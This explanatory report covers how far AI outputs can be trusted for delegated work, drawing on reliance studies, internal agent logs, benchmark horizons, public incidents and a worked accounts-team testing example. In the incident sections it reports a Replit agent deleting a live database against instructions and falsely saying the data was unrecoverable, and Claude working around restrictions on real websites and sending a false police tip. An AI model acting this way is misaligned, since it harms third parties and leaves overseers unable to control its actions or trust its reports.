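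In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

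Doctors given sound advice scored 85% on average, and those given advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, the drop on the altered ones was about 28 points. The training therefore did not protect these doctors from plausible errors. It might still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Advice that is wrong in half of all cases would also be unusual in practice.

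### Warnings and displayed confidence

A warning is very easy to add, but it can reduce trust in right and wrong answers alike. Suppose a model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly and a user accepts 95% of its answers, whether right or wrong. A warning that lowers both acceptance rates to 80% prevents three errors but makes the user reject 12 more correct answers. The user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the warning is worthwhile depends on the stakes.

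In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in pictures, see a model's advice, and then answer again. The researchers tested adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain passages, and leaving the final answer for the user to work out. These measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally did not make them better overall at choosing when to follow it. In some conditions, people became more confident after choosing wrongly.

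Information about the particular answer has worked better. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which comes from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to its actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

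This can only help to the extent that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Wording that expresses doubt about a random selection of answers would act like a general warning. Most users can't see the model's internal probabilities, and the confidence that models state in words is often barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Links to sources may help for a different reason. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give the reader something to check.

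All three experiments measured whether people accept an answer they have already been shown. None tested whether people get better at deciding in advance which tasks to hand over to a model, which is the choice a map is meant to guide.

### When people sense the boundary

People seem to notice a model's limits when an error is visible in the output itself. The developers rejected more than half of the AI's code, and readers in Kim's experiment relied less on explanations that contradicted themselves. The people who checked anagrams in the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues also noticed the model's errors.

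People do much worse when spotting the model's error would require redoing the work. The brand recommendations read well, and nothing in them pointed to the interview details the model had missed. A consultant could find the error only by going back through the interviews, which was the work the model seemed to have saved. Expertise was not enough to catch the error, since the control group had the same expertise and mostly got the case right. The patients were even less able to spot errors, because they could not tell which symptoms mattered.

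Users also need more than the ability to notice bad output to judge whether delegation saves time. The developers saw and corrected the model's mistakes every day, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken by hand. METR obtained that comparison by randomly choosing which tasks would be done without AI. Without it, even an experienced user may be confidently wrong about which work to delegate, and months of further use may not correct the mistake.

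## Records of work delegated in practice

Companies that run AI agents keep logs of what people asked for and what the agents did. These logs cover far more tasks than any trial could, including tasks that involve vague requests, broken tools or unwritten background knowledge, which most tests leave out. But the logs cover only tasks that people chose to delegate, which are often the ones they expected the agents to do well.

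Suppose a model gets 95% of a hospital's routine letters right but only 30% of its staff rotas. In the first month, staff delegate equal numbers of both, and the log shows about 63% success. They learn that the model often gets rotas wrong and soon delegate 95 letters for every 5 rotas. The log now shows about 92% success, although the model has not changed. The new figure describes the mix of work that staff now delegate, but a manager who applied it to rotas would greatly overestimate the model's reliability on them.

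Another distortion arises because a model usually decides whether a task in the log succeeded. Few companies have enough people to read everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half of their working week to read all the output of their own agents.

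### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the coding agents that the company's researchers use finished a delegated task without human help. The table gives the success rates from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), sorted by how long each task would take a person.

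| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those involving writing code to run models and serve them to users. This 54-percentage-point gap is much wider than the 11-point gap between the two task lengths in October. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter on average, but a researcher deciding what to delegate would probably learn more from the kind of task than from its length.

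Researchers value the agents highly despite these failures. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and people interviewed for the report still complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop". The high median makes sense if researchers can usually spot a failed attempt quickly, because they lose little by trying.

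### How OpenAI decided what counted as success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report of the same name published in September, describes the method. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the researchers sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would take, leaving out those whose outcome was uncertain. The November figures come from an updated method, so some details may have changed.

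Leaving out uncertain outcomes can move the success rate in either direction. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 45 fail and 15 are unclear, the published rate would be 40 of 85, or 47%. The true rate could be from 40% to 55%. Tasks with a clear outcome may also be easier for agents, since developers can train models on work that a program can check.

The November figures count only unaided successes, so they exclude tasks that agents completed with human help. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate with help was more than double the unaided rate. If that were still true in October, supervised agents would have completed over 70% of these tasks, although the share needing help has probably fallen. The unaided rate is the relevant one for a researcher who plans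 to leave an agent running overnight, but a researcher who will be watching can expect to finish more.

OpenAI also has evidence that does not depend on a model's judgement. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they have not moved to another channel staffed by people. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. People could have stopped asking for other reasons, but these declines support the claim that agents are good at fixing problems with research infrastructure.

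### Better agents or different tasks

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not measure improvement in the agents alone. Suppose agents succeed on 70% of one kind of task and 15% of another throughout the year. If the easier kind grows from 15% to 56% of delegated tasks, the overall rate rises from 23% to 46% even though the agents have not improved.

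Such a large shift seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Public models improved greatly over the same months, and the September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Separating the two effects would require giving old and new agents the same tasks.

The September report also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. The log contains too few planning tasks to establish how reliable agents are at planning. They might do it badly, or researchers might simply have kept that work for themselves.

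### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

OpenAI's agents succeed far less often than they would if METR's time horizons applied directly to office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares such horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google, which published its figures with its model Gemini 4 Argon. He concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of research task an agent can complete.

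Naam compares horizons, meaning the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The METR benchmark horizons are estimates derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For matching models, the estimated METR horizon is 33 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times Google's.

Naam also compares the in-house figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times Google's, so the in-house horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The smaller ratios then imply benchmark horizons of six to seven hours for the matching models. Much of the difference between the ratios of 33 and 133 therefore comes from comparing the in-house record with a stronger model.

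Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It says AI is automating some components of that work, but people remain involved.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's two published bands supports Naam's in-house figure. If we treat the bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's logistic curve through the success rates, we get these horizons:

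| Required success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to 12, but it is sensitive to small changes in the success rate because the tasks in both bands take far longer than 16 minutes. If success in the longer band were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be about 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would barely change in either case.

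The two rows also lead to different conclusions about progress. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts predicted, and in this calculation it hardly grew. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tests, but still fast.

### Why the two horizons measure different things

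Some in-house tasks are impossible for any agent, for example because a file is missing or the researcher never said what they wanted. METR tries to remove such tasks from its tests. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the recorded success rate could not exceed 80%. Under that assumption, the same calculation gives an 80% horizon on the remaining tasks of about 19 minutes in March and 44 minutes in October. Nobody has published the actual share of impossible tasks. Naam's article addresses this objection.

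The time estimates may not be comparable either. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a 12-minute task would take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours by METR's rough conversion factor of 5 to 18. This alone could explain much of the gap between 12 minutes and Naam's benchmark figure of more than six hours.

The scoring also differs. A program usually scores METR's runs, whereas OpenAI's classifier infers from the record whether a researcher got what they asked for. As METR's follow-up work suggests, some of the gap probably reflects real shortcomings that automatic scoring misses. This supports Naam's argument that real work is messier than benchmark work.

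Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates from another index, with their own errors, rather than METR's measurements of the same models on its tasks. METR's direct measurements already have wide margins of error for long tasks, so an indirect estimate of a 26.7-hour 80% horizon deserves even less confidence.

The true gap could be larger or smaller than the recorded one, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If OpenAI's researchers delegate mostly what they expect to work, agents would do worse on a random sample of research tasks. But starting an agent takes little effort, so researchers can also delegate tasks that are unlikely to succeed, and a log with many of these would make the agents look worse than they are.

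The factor of 33 is therefore a poor estimate of how much METR's tests overstate ability, because it also reflects differences in how time was measured, which tasks were used and what counted as success. Naam's practical point still holds, though. If an office saw a published 80% horizon of six hours and let a model work unattended on tasks that take its own employees up to six hours, it would probably see far more than one failure in five.

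Naam leaves Anthropic out of most of the comparison because the company has not released equally detailed data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's research and development that AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure measures how much work Claude does, not how often it succeeds. Claude also supplied some of the ratings.

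Outsiders cannot easily check such records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

### Longer tasks in the Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic publishes success rates for its customers' tasks in a series of reports, the Anthropic Economic Index. The January 2026 report covers a million conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product, and a million transcripts from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The data come from November 2025, so they predate several generations of models. According to The Decoder, Claude read the anonymised transcripts and estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the task was completed successfully.

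Anthropic found that success fell as the time a person would need increased, as it does in METR's tests. But the figures in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) show longer time horizons than METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Source | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| METR's tests | About 2 hours |
| Business use through the API | About 3.5 hours |
| Conversations on Claude.ai | About 19 hours |

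This is the opposite of Naam's result. Agents seem to do much worse in OpenAI's records than on benchmarks, while Claude seems to do almost ten times better on Claude.ai. Claude was probably not that much more capable in conversation than in METR's tests. A person in a conversation can correct a mistake, supply a missing fact or split a 19-hour project into smaller requests, and the result still counts as a success. OpenAI's figures exclude any task where a person had to step in.

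People on Claude.ai also choose what to ask. Someone who expects the model to fail at a 19-hour project never starts the conversation, so the data don't include that failure. Transcripts end before anyone uses the answer. If one of the consultants had thanked the model for a fluent but wrong brand recommendation and ended the conversation, a judge reading the transcript could easily have recorded a success.

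The 19-hour figure therefore suggests that people often make progress on long projects when they stay involved, but it is of little use as a limit on delegation. The API figure is closer to the results an office would get if it sent the model complete requests with no conversation, but it too depends on Claude's judgement and on which tasks businesses chose to automate.

The January report found that as tasks became more complex, the time saved rose faster than the success rate fell. Claude succeeded on 66% of tasks that needed a college degree. Suppose a person notices every failure at once and redoes the work by hand. Delegating a 30-minute task that takes the model 3 minutes and succeeds 75% of the time then saves an average of 19.5 minutes. Delegating a four-hour task that takes the model 12 minutes and succeeds 60% of the time saves an average of 132 minutes. The harder task saves more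 time despite its lower success rate, provided that people find the failures. Once it took failures into account, Anthropic cut its forecasts of productivity gains roughly in half.

Success also varies with the user's experience. The March report found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations. PPC Land reports that the difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the type of task, the model, the country and the use case. The sample was a million conversations and API transcripts from one week in February.

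Anthropic (2026) suggests that users may learn by doing, or that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start. It is also possible that the users who remain after six months are those whose work suited the product all along, since people who get poor results tend to stop using it. An office that measures success among its keenest users should therefore expect a lower rate when it gives the model to everyone else.

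### A deleted database

Logs measure common failures fairly well, but the failures that matter most may be too rare to appear in a sample. Public incidents provide some evidence of how much damage such failures can do. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software firm Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, even though Lemkin had told it to make no further changes.

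The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but restoring it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company announced that it would automatically separate test databases from live ones. It also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

The agent could do this much damage because it had permission to change live data. An instruction to leave the database alone did not limit the loss, because it relied on the agent to follow it. The separation Replit introduced works even if the agent ignores instructions. A tested backup also matters because it lets people restore the data within hours. The agent was wrong about whether the damage was permanent.

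### Invented citations in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines were not deterring the practice.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with material that an AI had invented. The database had more than 500 entries by late 2025 and has kept growing. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, who may not have known how to look up a case.

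Checking citations costs a lawyer little compared with the loss from filing an invented one. Suppose it costs $50 to look up every citation in a brief, and an invented case leads to a $5,000 fine. If the lookup finds every invented case, it saves money on average when more than one brief in a hundred contains one. The loss also includes harm to the client's position and the lawyer's reputation, so the check is worthwhile at even lower error rates. But it confirms only that a case exists, and checking whether the case supports the argument still takes a careful reading.

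The stakes of a task can depend on how its output is used, which someone who looks only at the task can miss. The loss from a faulty legal brief comes from what the court does with it, even though drafting one looks like office work and a typing error in it would matter little.

### Unintended actions on real websites

An error in a delegated task may affect people other than the person who delegated it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

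In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. According to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The harm from an action like this depends heavily on how soon somebody notices it. If an officer had acted on the tip, the harm would have grown during those two months and fallen on the police or on someone named in the tip, neither of whom had agreed to take part. Mistakes in evaluations can do similar harm unless the evaluation is cut off from real systems.

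### Incident counts without a denominator

These cases don't show how often such failures happen. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of attempts as well as the number of failures, and public lists contain only the failures. Nobody has counted the court filings that AI helped to write. If there were 500 with invented material, the rate would be 1% for a total of 50,000 filings but 0.01% for a total of five million.

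The count of failures is also incomplete, because Charlotin's database can include only fabrications that someone noticed and a court addressed. It omits false citations that the other side never looked up, so even with a reliable denominator, it would give only a minimum failure rate.

Trends in such counts are just as hard to interpret. If invented citations double in a year while AI-assisted filings triple, the rate per filing falls by a third. The count may also rise while the rate stays steady, because judges get better at spotting invented cases. Companies are hard to compare too, because one that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will have more known incidents than one that does neither.

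Aviation regulators can set a safety target per flight hour because airlines record the hours. An office can similarly calculate how often its delegated work fails if it logs every task it delegates, including the uneventful ones. Public incidents are more useful for estimating the size of a loss than its likelihood. After the Replit case, for example, a company can estimate what the deletion of its customer records would cost before it gives an agent permission to change them.

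## Setting limits by stakes inside an organisation

Published tests and company logs describe other people's tasks, so an office has to measure a model's error rate on its own work. Suppose an accounts team wants to use a model to code invoices (assign each one to a ledger account such as travel or rent), answer supplier emails and approve payments. The team receives 2,000 invoices and 600 supplier emails a month.

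### Running the test

The team first lists the types of task it might delegate. Staff should be able to recognise each type before they start, and errors within a type should have similar consequences. The team lists foreign-currency invoices separately, because exchange rates and foreign taxes might cause extra mistakes. Beside each type it notes what harm an error would cause, whether anyone could undo it and who else relies on the result. *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise* (Eisele, 2026) recommends weighing similar factors when deciding how much authority to give an agent.

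It then draws a random sample of real instances from recent months, which brings in the badly scanned receipts and half-finished email threads that staff would probably leave out if they chose examples from memory.

The team writes the pass criteria before anyone sees an output, because graders can lower the standard when an answer is fluent. An invoice passes if the company's auditor would accept the ledger code. For emails, the criteria separate minor faults, such as a wrong reference number, from serious ones, such as a promise to pay a disputed bill. The criteria must also define where a task begins and ends. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of a billing dispute that takes several messages to resolve. The tester has to decide beforehand how to count a dispute that the model hands to a person halfway through.

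Clerks do the same instances as the model, which provides the clerks' error rate needed for the cost comparison. Graders receive both sets of work in random order and in the same format, without knowing who did which. This stops them from treating the model more harshly or more kindly than the clerks. The model then repeats some instances several times to show whether it makes the same errors on every run.

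Graders record minor and serious errors separately. An average score would hide one leaked bank account number among a hundred polite replies.

### How many successes are enough

If a model succeeds on a share r of instances, the chance that n independent instances all succeed is r^n. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 4.7% chance of getting 29 in a row right. A team that sees 29 successes and no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, because a worse model would produce that result less than one time in 20. In general, the test needs:

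r^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r)

The table gives the number of trials for three success rates, and how many more the team needs if it sees one error.

| Success rate to show with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A test of n instances with no errors shows that the error rate is below about 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a small error rate f, the natural logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f, so the number of trials needed is about 3/f. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same rule to a target of one failure in a billion, which would take about three billion runs.

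A test that allows no errors will often reject a good model. A model with a 0.5% error rate makes half the errors that a 99% standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 instances without one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats this wrongful rejection as one of two risks to balance, along with the risk of accepting a system that is not good enough. A test of about 1,950 instances that allows 12 errors would meet the same standard and accept the better model about 80% of the time. An office that can't run a test of that size will sometimes keep work it could have delegated.

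The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the team runs 60 invoices five times each and finds no errors. If the model always gives the same result on the same invoice, these 300 runs count as only 60 trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is 5% instead of 1%. Three hundred invoices from the same few suppliers are not fully independent either, because one confusing layout can cause many errors.

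Repeating a test makes it easier to pass by luck. If a model's true success rate is 90% and the team tries five prompts, each on a separate set of 29 invoices, there is about a 21% chance that at least one prompt gets a perfect score. The team should therefore choose its prompt on one set of invoices and run the final test on another.

Graders miss some errors. If they notice only half, 300 instances with no recorded errors support an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate, not 1%. Adding a few known errors to the sample shows what share the graders find.

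### Matching the sample to future work

A test predicts future errors only if its instances resemble future work. Engineers call the mix of requests that a system will meet its operational profile. The overall error rate is the error rate on each type of task, weighted by how often that type occurs:

overall error rate = sum over types of (share of work × error rate)

Suppose 95% of the team's invoices are domestic, with an error rate of 0.8%, and 5% are in foreign currencies, with an error rate of 15%. The overall error rate is about 1.5%. A test with equal numbers of each would give 7.9%. If the company bought a foreign subsidiary and the foreign share rose to 30%, the overall rate would rise to about 5.1% without any change in the model.

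*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, when the tasks come from a stated operational profile, meaning the expected mix of tasks. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o correctly answered 91% of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55% of multiple-choice questions from school reading exams. A user whose questions are 90% yes-or-no and 10% multiple-choice would see about 87% success, and one with the opposite mix would see about 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the two kinds of question, so its success rate would fall only from 89% to 85%.

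The smaller GPT-4o mini got 82% on the same exam questions, so GPT-4o's 55% may partly reflect a fault in the test. Either way, the more uneven a model's performance is, the more its error rate depends on who uses it.

The method also uses results on one type of task in the estimate for a related type, which helps when a type has few test instances. But it assumes that every task starts in a new session, so it excludes agents that carry information from one task to the next. The researchers also took the mix of tasks from the sizes of public test sets, not from real use. An office can estimate its own mix better by counting its past requests. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) sorts a usage log by features that predict difficulty, and treats the resulting shares as uncertain when the log is short.

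Rare invoice types need extra test cases, because a random sample of 400 invoices contains only about 20 in foreign currencies. The team can test more of them and then weight the results to match each type's real share of invoices, as Zhao recommends.

Testing a model on the worst invoices anyone can find reveals faults to fix, but it doesn't show how often they will occur. Zhao compares this to a driving lesson, in which the instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres, rather than a driving exam. In a classic study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, the accounts team gains little from perfecting its prompt for an invoice it will never see again.

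A random sample can miss a fault that affects only one narrow kind of input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), about 82% of a small open model's failures on one template for maths problems occurred with a single value, the fraction 2/7. If a similar trigger were present in 1% of invoices, a random sample of 100 would miss it 37% of the time. The team needs both kinds of test, but only the results from the representative sample belong in the error rate.

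### The accounts team's results

The invented team tests 400 random invoices and 300 random emails, but payment approval needs a different sample. The company should refuse only about 2% of invoices, and the costly error is to approve one of them. A random sample of 300 would contain about six, and even if the model refused all six, it could still miss up to 39% of such invoices in general. Its accuracy over the whole sample might be nearly perfect only because most invoices are fine. The team therefore collects 60 past invoices that the company should have refused, including duplicates and invoices with wrong amounts or altered bank details.

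| Task and error | Errors in test | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Loss per error | Can anyone undo it? | Mode of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic invoices: wrong code | 3 of 380 | 2.0% | $40 | Yes, until the accounts close | Delegate, and check 50 a month |
| Foreign-currency invoices: wrong code | 3 of 20 | 34% | $400 | Yes, but tax filings may need correcting | Keep, and test more |
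| Supplier emails: serious error | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | $5,000 | No, once sent | The model drafts, a person reads and sends |
| Payments: bad invoice approved | 1 of 60 | 7.7% | $8,000 on average, at most $250,000 | Rarely | The model flags problems, a person approves |

The decision is easiest for domestic invoices. At the highest plausible error rate, the model would miscode about 39 of the 1,900 invoices each month, at a cost of about $1,540. Checking every invoice at $1 each would cost $1,900, more than the errors it could prevent. Clerks' time costs $3 per invoice, and they got 7 of the 380 test invoices wrong. Letting the model code domestic invoices unchecked therefore saves $5,700 a month, with no loss of accuracy that the test could detect.

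For emails, the test found no serious errors but can't rule out six a month, which would cost $30,000 in total. Reading every draft costs $300 a month. If the reader catches every serious error, reading is worthwhile until serious errors fall below one in 10,000 emails. To show by testing that the rate is that low, the team would need 30,000 emails with no serious error, which is 50 months of work.

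The payment results are less clear. The clerks approved 3 of the 60 bad invoices and the model approved 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reason to keep a person involved is that a second check costs little compared with paying a bad invoice. No bad invoice got past both the model and the clerks, but with only 60 invoices, the true rate of joint misses could still be as high as about 5%. Results from past fraud are also an unreliable guide to future fraud, because fraudsters can study what the model accepts and change their invoices to match.

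### Safety levels and aviation targets

Several industries already set stricter requirements where failures would do more harm. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers automatic protection systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, uses four safety integrity levels. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would cause harm without the protection, decide how often they could tolerate it, and calculate how much the protection must reduce that frequency. For a system that acts only when called on, level 1 allows between one dangerous failure in 10 demands and one in 100, while level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

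The accounts team, which receives about 480 bad invoices a year, can apply the same reasoning. If it can tolerate paying one of these a year, the approval process may miss at most one in 480, which is in the range of level 2. To show this by testing alone, the process would have to catch about 1,440 bad invoices in a row, as many as the team receives in three years.

Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is far beyond what testing can show. Manufacturers meet this target through design rules, analysis and backup systems. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. According to Rabanser and colleagues, aviation software standards also require deterministic behaviour, meaning the same input always gives the same output.

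Language models fit these methods badly. Their outputs can vary, nobody can trace an answer back to a written requirement, and two models often make the same mistake, so a second model is a much weaker backup than a second independent system. A company can still apply the standards to the process around the model. For example, if a payment system blocks any transfer to a new bank account until a person has phoned the supplier, engineers can test that system like any other software.

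### The FDA's framework and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades a model's risk in one particular use. Its draft guidance from January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, covers AI that companies use to produce evidence about drugs and biological products. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a seven-step process in which the company defines the question, defines the model's context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to establish that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough.

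The risk depends on model influence (how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (the harm from a wrong decision). In the accounts example, a wrongly approved payment does the same harm whoever approves it, but the model has much less influence if it only flags problems for a person. The team can therefore reduce the risk by changing how it uses the model.

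This suits language models better than a fixed failure target because the assessment applies to one use at a time. However, a model's influence in practice may differ from its influence on paper. The consultants in the brand case had the final say and all the evidence they needed, and many still followed GPT-4 to the wrong answer. An office should count a model's influence as low only if it has measured how often staff overrule the model when the model is wrong. A company that rents a commercial model also can't examine the training data, which makes it harder to document how the model was developed.

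The EU AI Act sets duties by category of use. Its high-risk categories include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, as well as AI that performs a safety function in regulated products. Providers of such systems must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening applicants and assessing creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

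The Act sets no general maximum error rate, so a company that must comply still needs its own test to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must find. Coding invoices would normally fall outside the high-risk categories, but staff could use the same assistant to rank job applicants, which would normally fall within them. A company therefore needs rules for what staff may ask the assistant to do, in addition to approving the software.

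### Tiers of authority

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, turns the same principle into rules for agents. It grades tasks by several features, and three matter most here: criticality (how bad a failure would be), reversibility (whether anyone can undo it) and verifiability (how easily someone can check the result).

For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent can have standing permission to act. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, it should get access only when it needs it, only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. Agents with little track record would face mandatory oversight and limits on the value of their transactions. If a task fails, the system can automatically reassign it when it is easy to undo, but should stop the work or bring in a person when the task is critical and can't be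 undone.

The accounts team could let the model approve invoices below a set value. Suppose 500 of its monthly invoices are for less than $100, and ten of those are bad. At the highest plausible error rate, the model would approve fewer than one bad invoice a month, and the team would lose less than $100. Having a clerk approve all 500 at $4 each costs $2,000. The team would also need a monthly limit for each supplier, because a fraudster could split a large bill into many small ones.

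The paper proposes a low-cost tier of delegation for routine work and a more expensive tier with stronger assurance for critical work. It warns that people with less money might have to accept the riskier tier, and that agents competing on price might skip safety checks. It therefore calls for "safety floors", mandatory checks that nobody can bypass to save money, on work such as financial transactions and health data. People who get too many requests for approval may start to approve them without reading, so the paper recommends adding friction only where stakes or uncertainty are high.

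Another proposal is to keep dividing a task until someone can check each part. This would help with payments, where a program can check the amount, the order number and the bank details separately. It would help less with an email, which can give the wrong impression even if each part is accurate.

These design proposals are not backed by experiments, and much of the paper concerns future markets in which agents hire one another. The paper notes that track records can mislead, because an agent can build a good one by accepting only easy tasks. An office would have the same problem if it gave a model more authority because the model had handled a thousand simple invoices.

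Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with more autonomy should meet higher reliability requirements. Coding assistants became popular despite their errors because programmers review the code before using it, but nobody reviews the actions of a customer-service agent that acts alone before they take effect. The researchers suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a trial to real use. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary from the same Princeton team, goes further and recommends certification before deployment.

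The principle is sound when reviewers find errors, but in the experiments with people they often missed them. If someone only glances at a model's work before clicking "approve", the model is close to autonomous in practice. An office should therefore base its requirements on the measured rate at which reviewers catch errors, whatever their job titles. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers can tune a model to score better without fixing the underlying faults, and that good scores could become an excuse to deploy an agent too early. They regard a good score as necessary but not sufficient.

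### Cost, false precision and maps that expire

Testing takes time that a small office may not have. If grading costs $3 an instance, the team's 760 instances cost $2,280, plus the clerks' time to do the same work. The savings on domestic invoices cover the grading in less than two weeks. For a task that comes up twice a year, a test would cost more than it could save, and someone should check the result each time instead. An office can also treat its first weeks of use as the test, by checking everything and recording the errors. This adds little work if the office would have checked everything anyway, and the instances are certain to be representative, although the checkers will know that the model did the work.

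A more serious objection is that figures such as 2.0% look more exact than they are. They account for luck in the choice of instances, but not for careless grading, a change in the mix of work or clustered errors. Even without these problems, a company that sets 95% limits for 40 types of task should expect up to two of them to be too low.

False precision matters only when a decision is close. The team would read every supplier email whether the limit was 0.5% or 2%, because reading them takes so little time. It would need a better estimate for domestic invoices if the loss per error were nearer $100, because checking might then be worthwhile.

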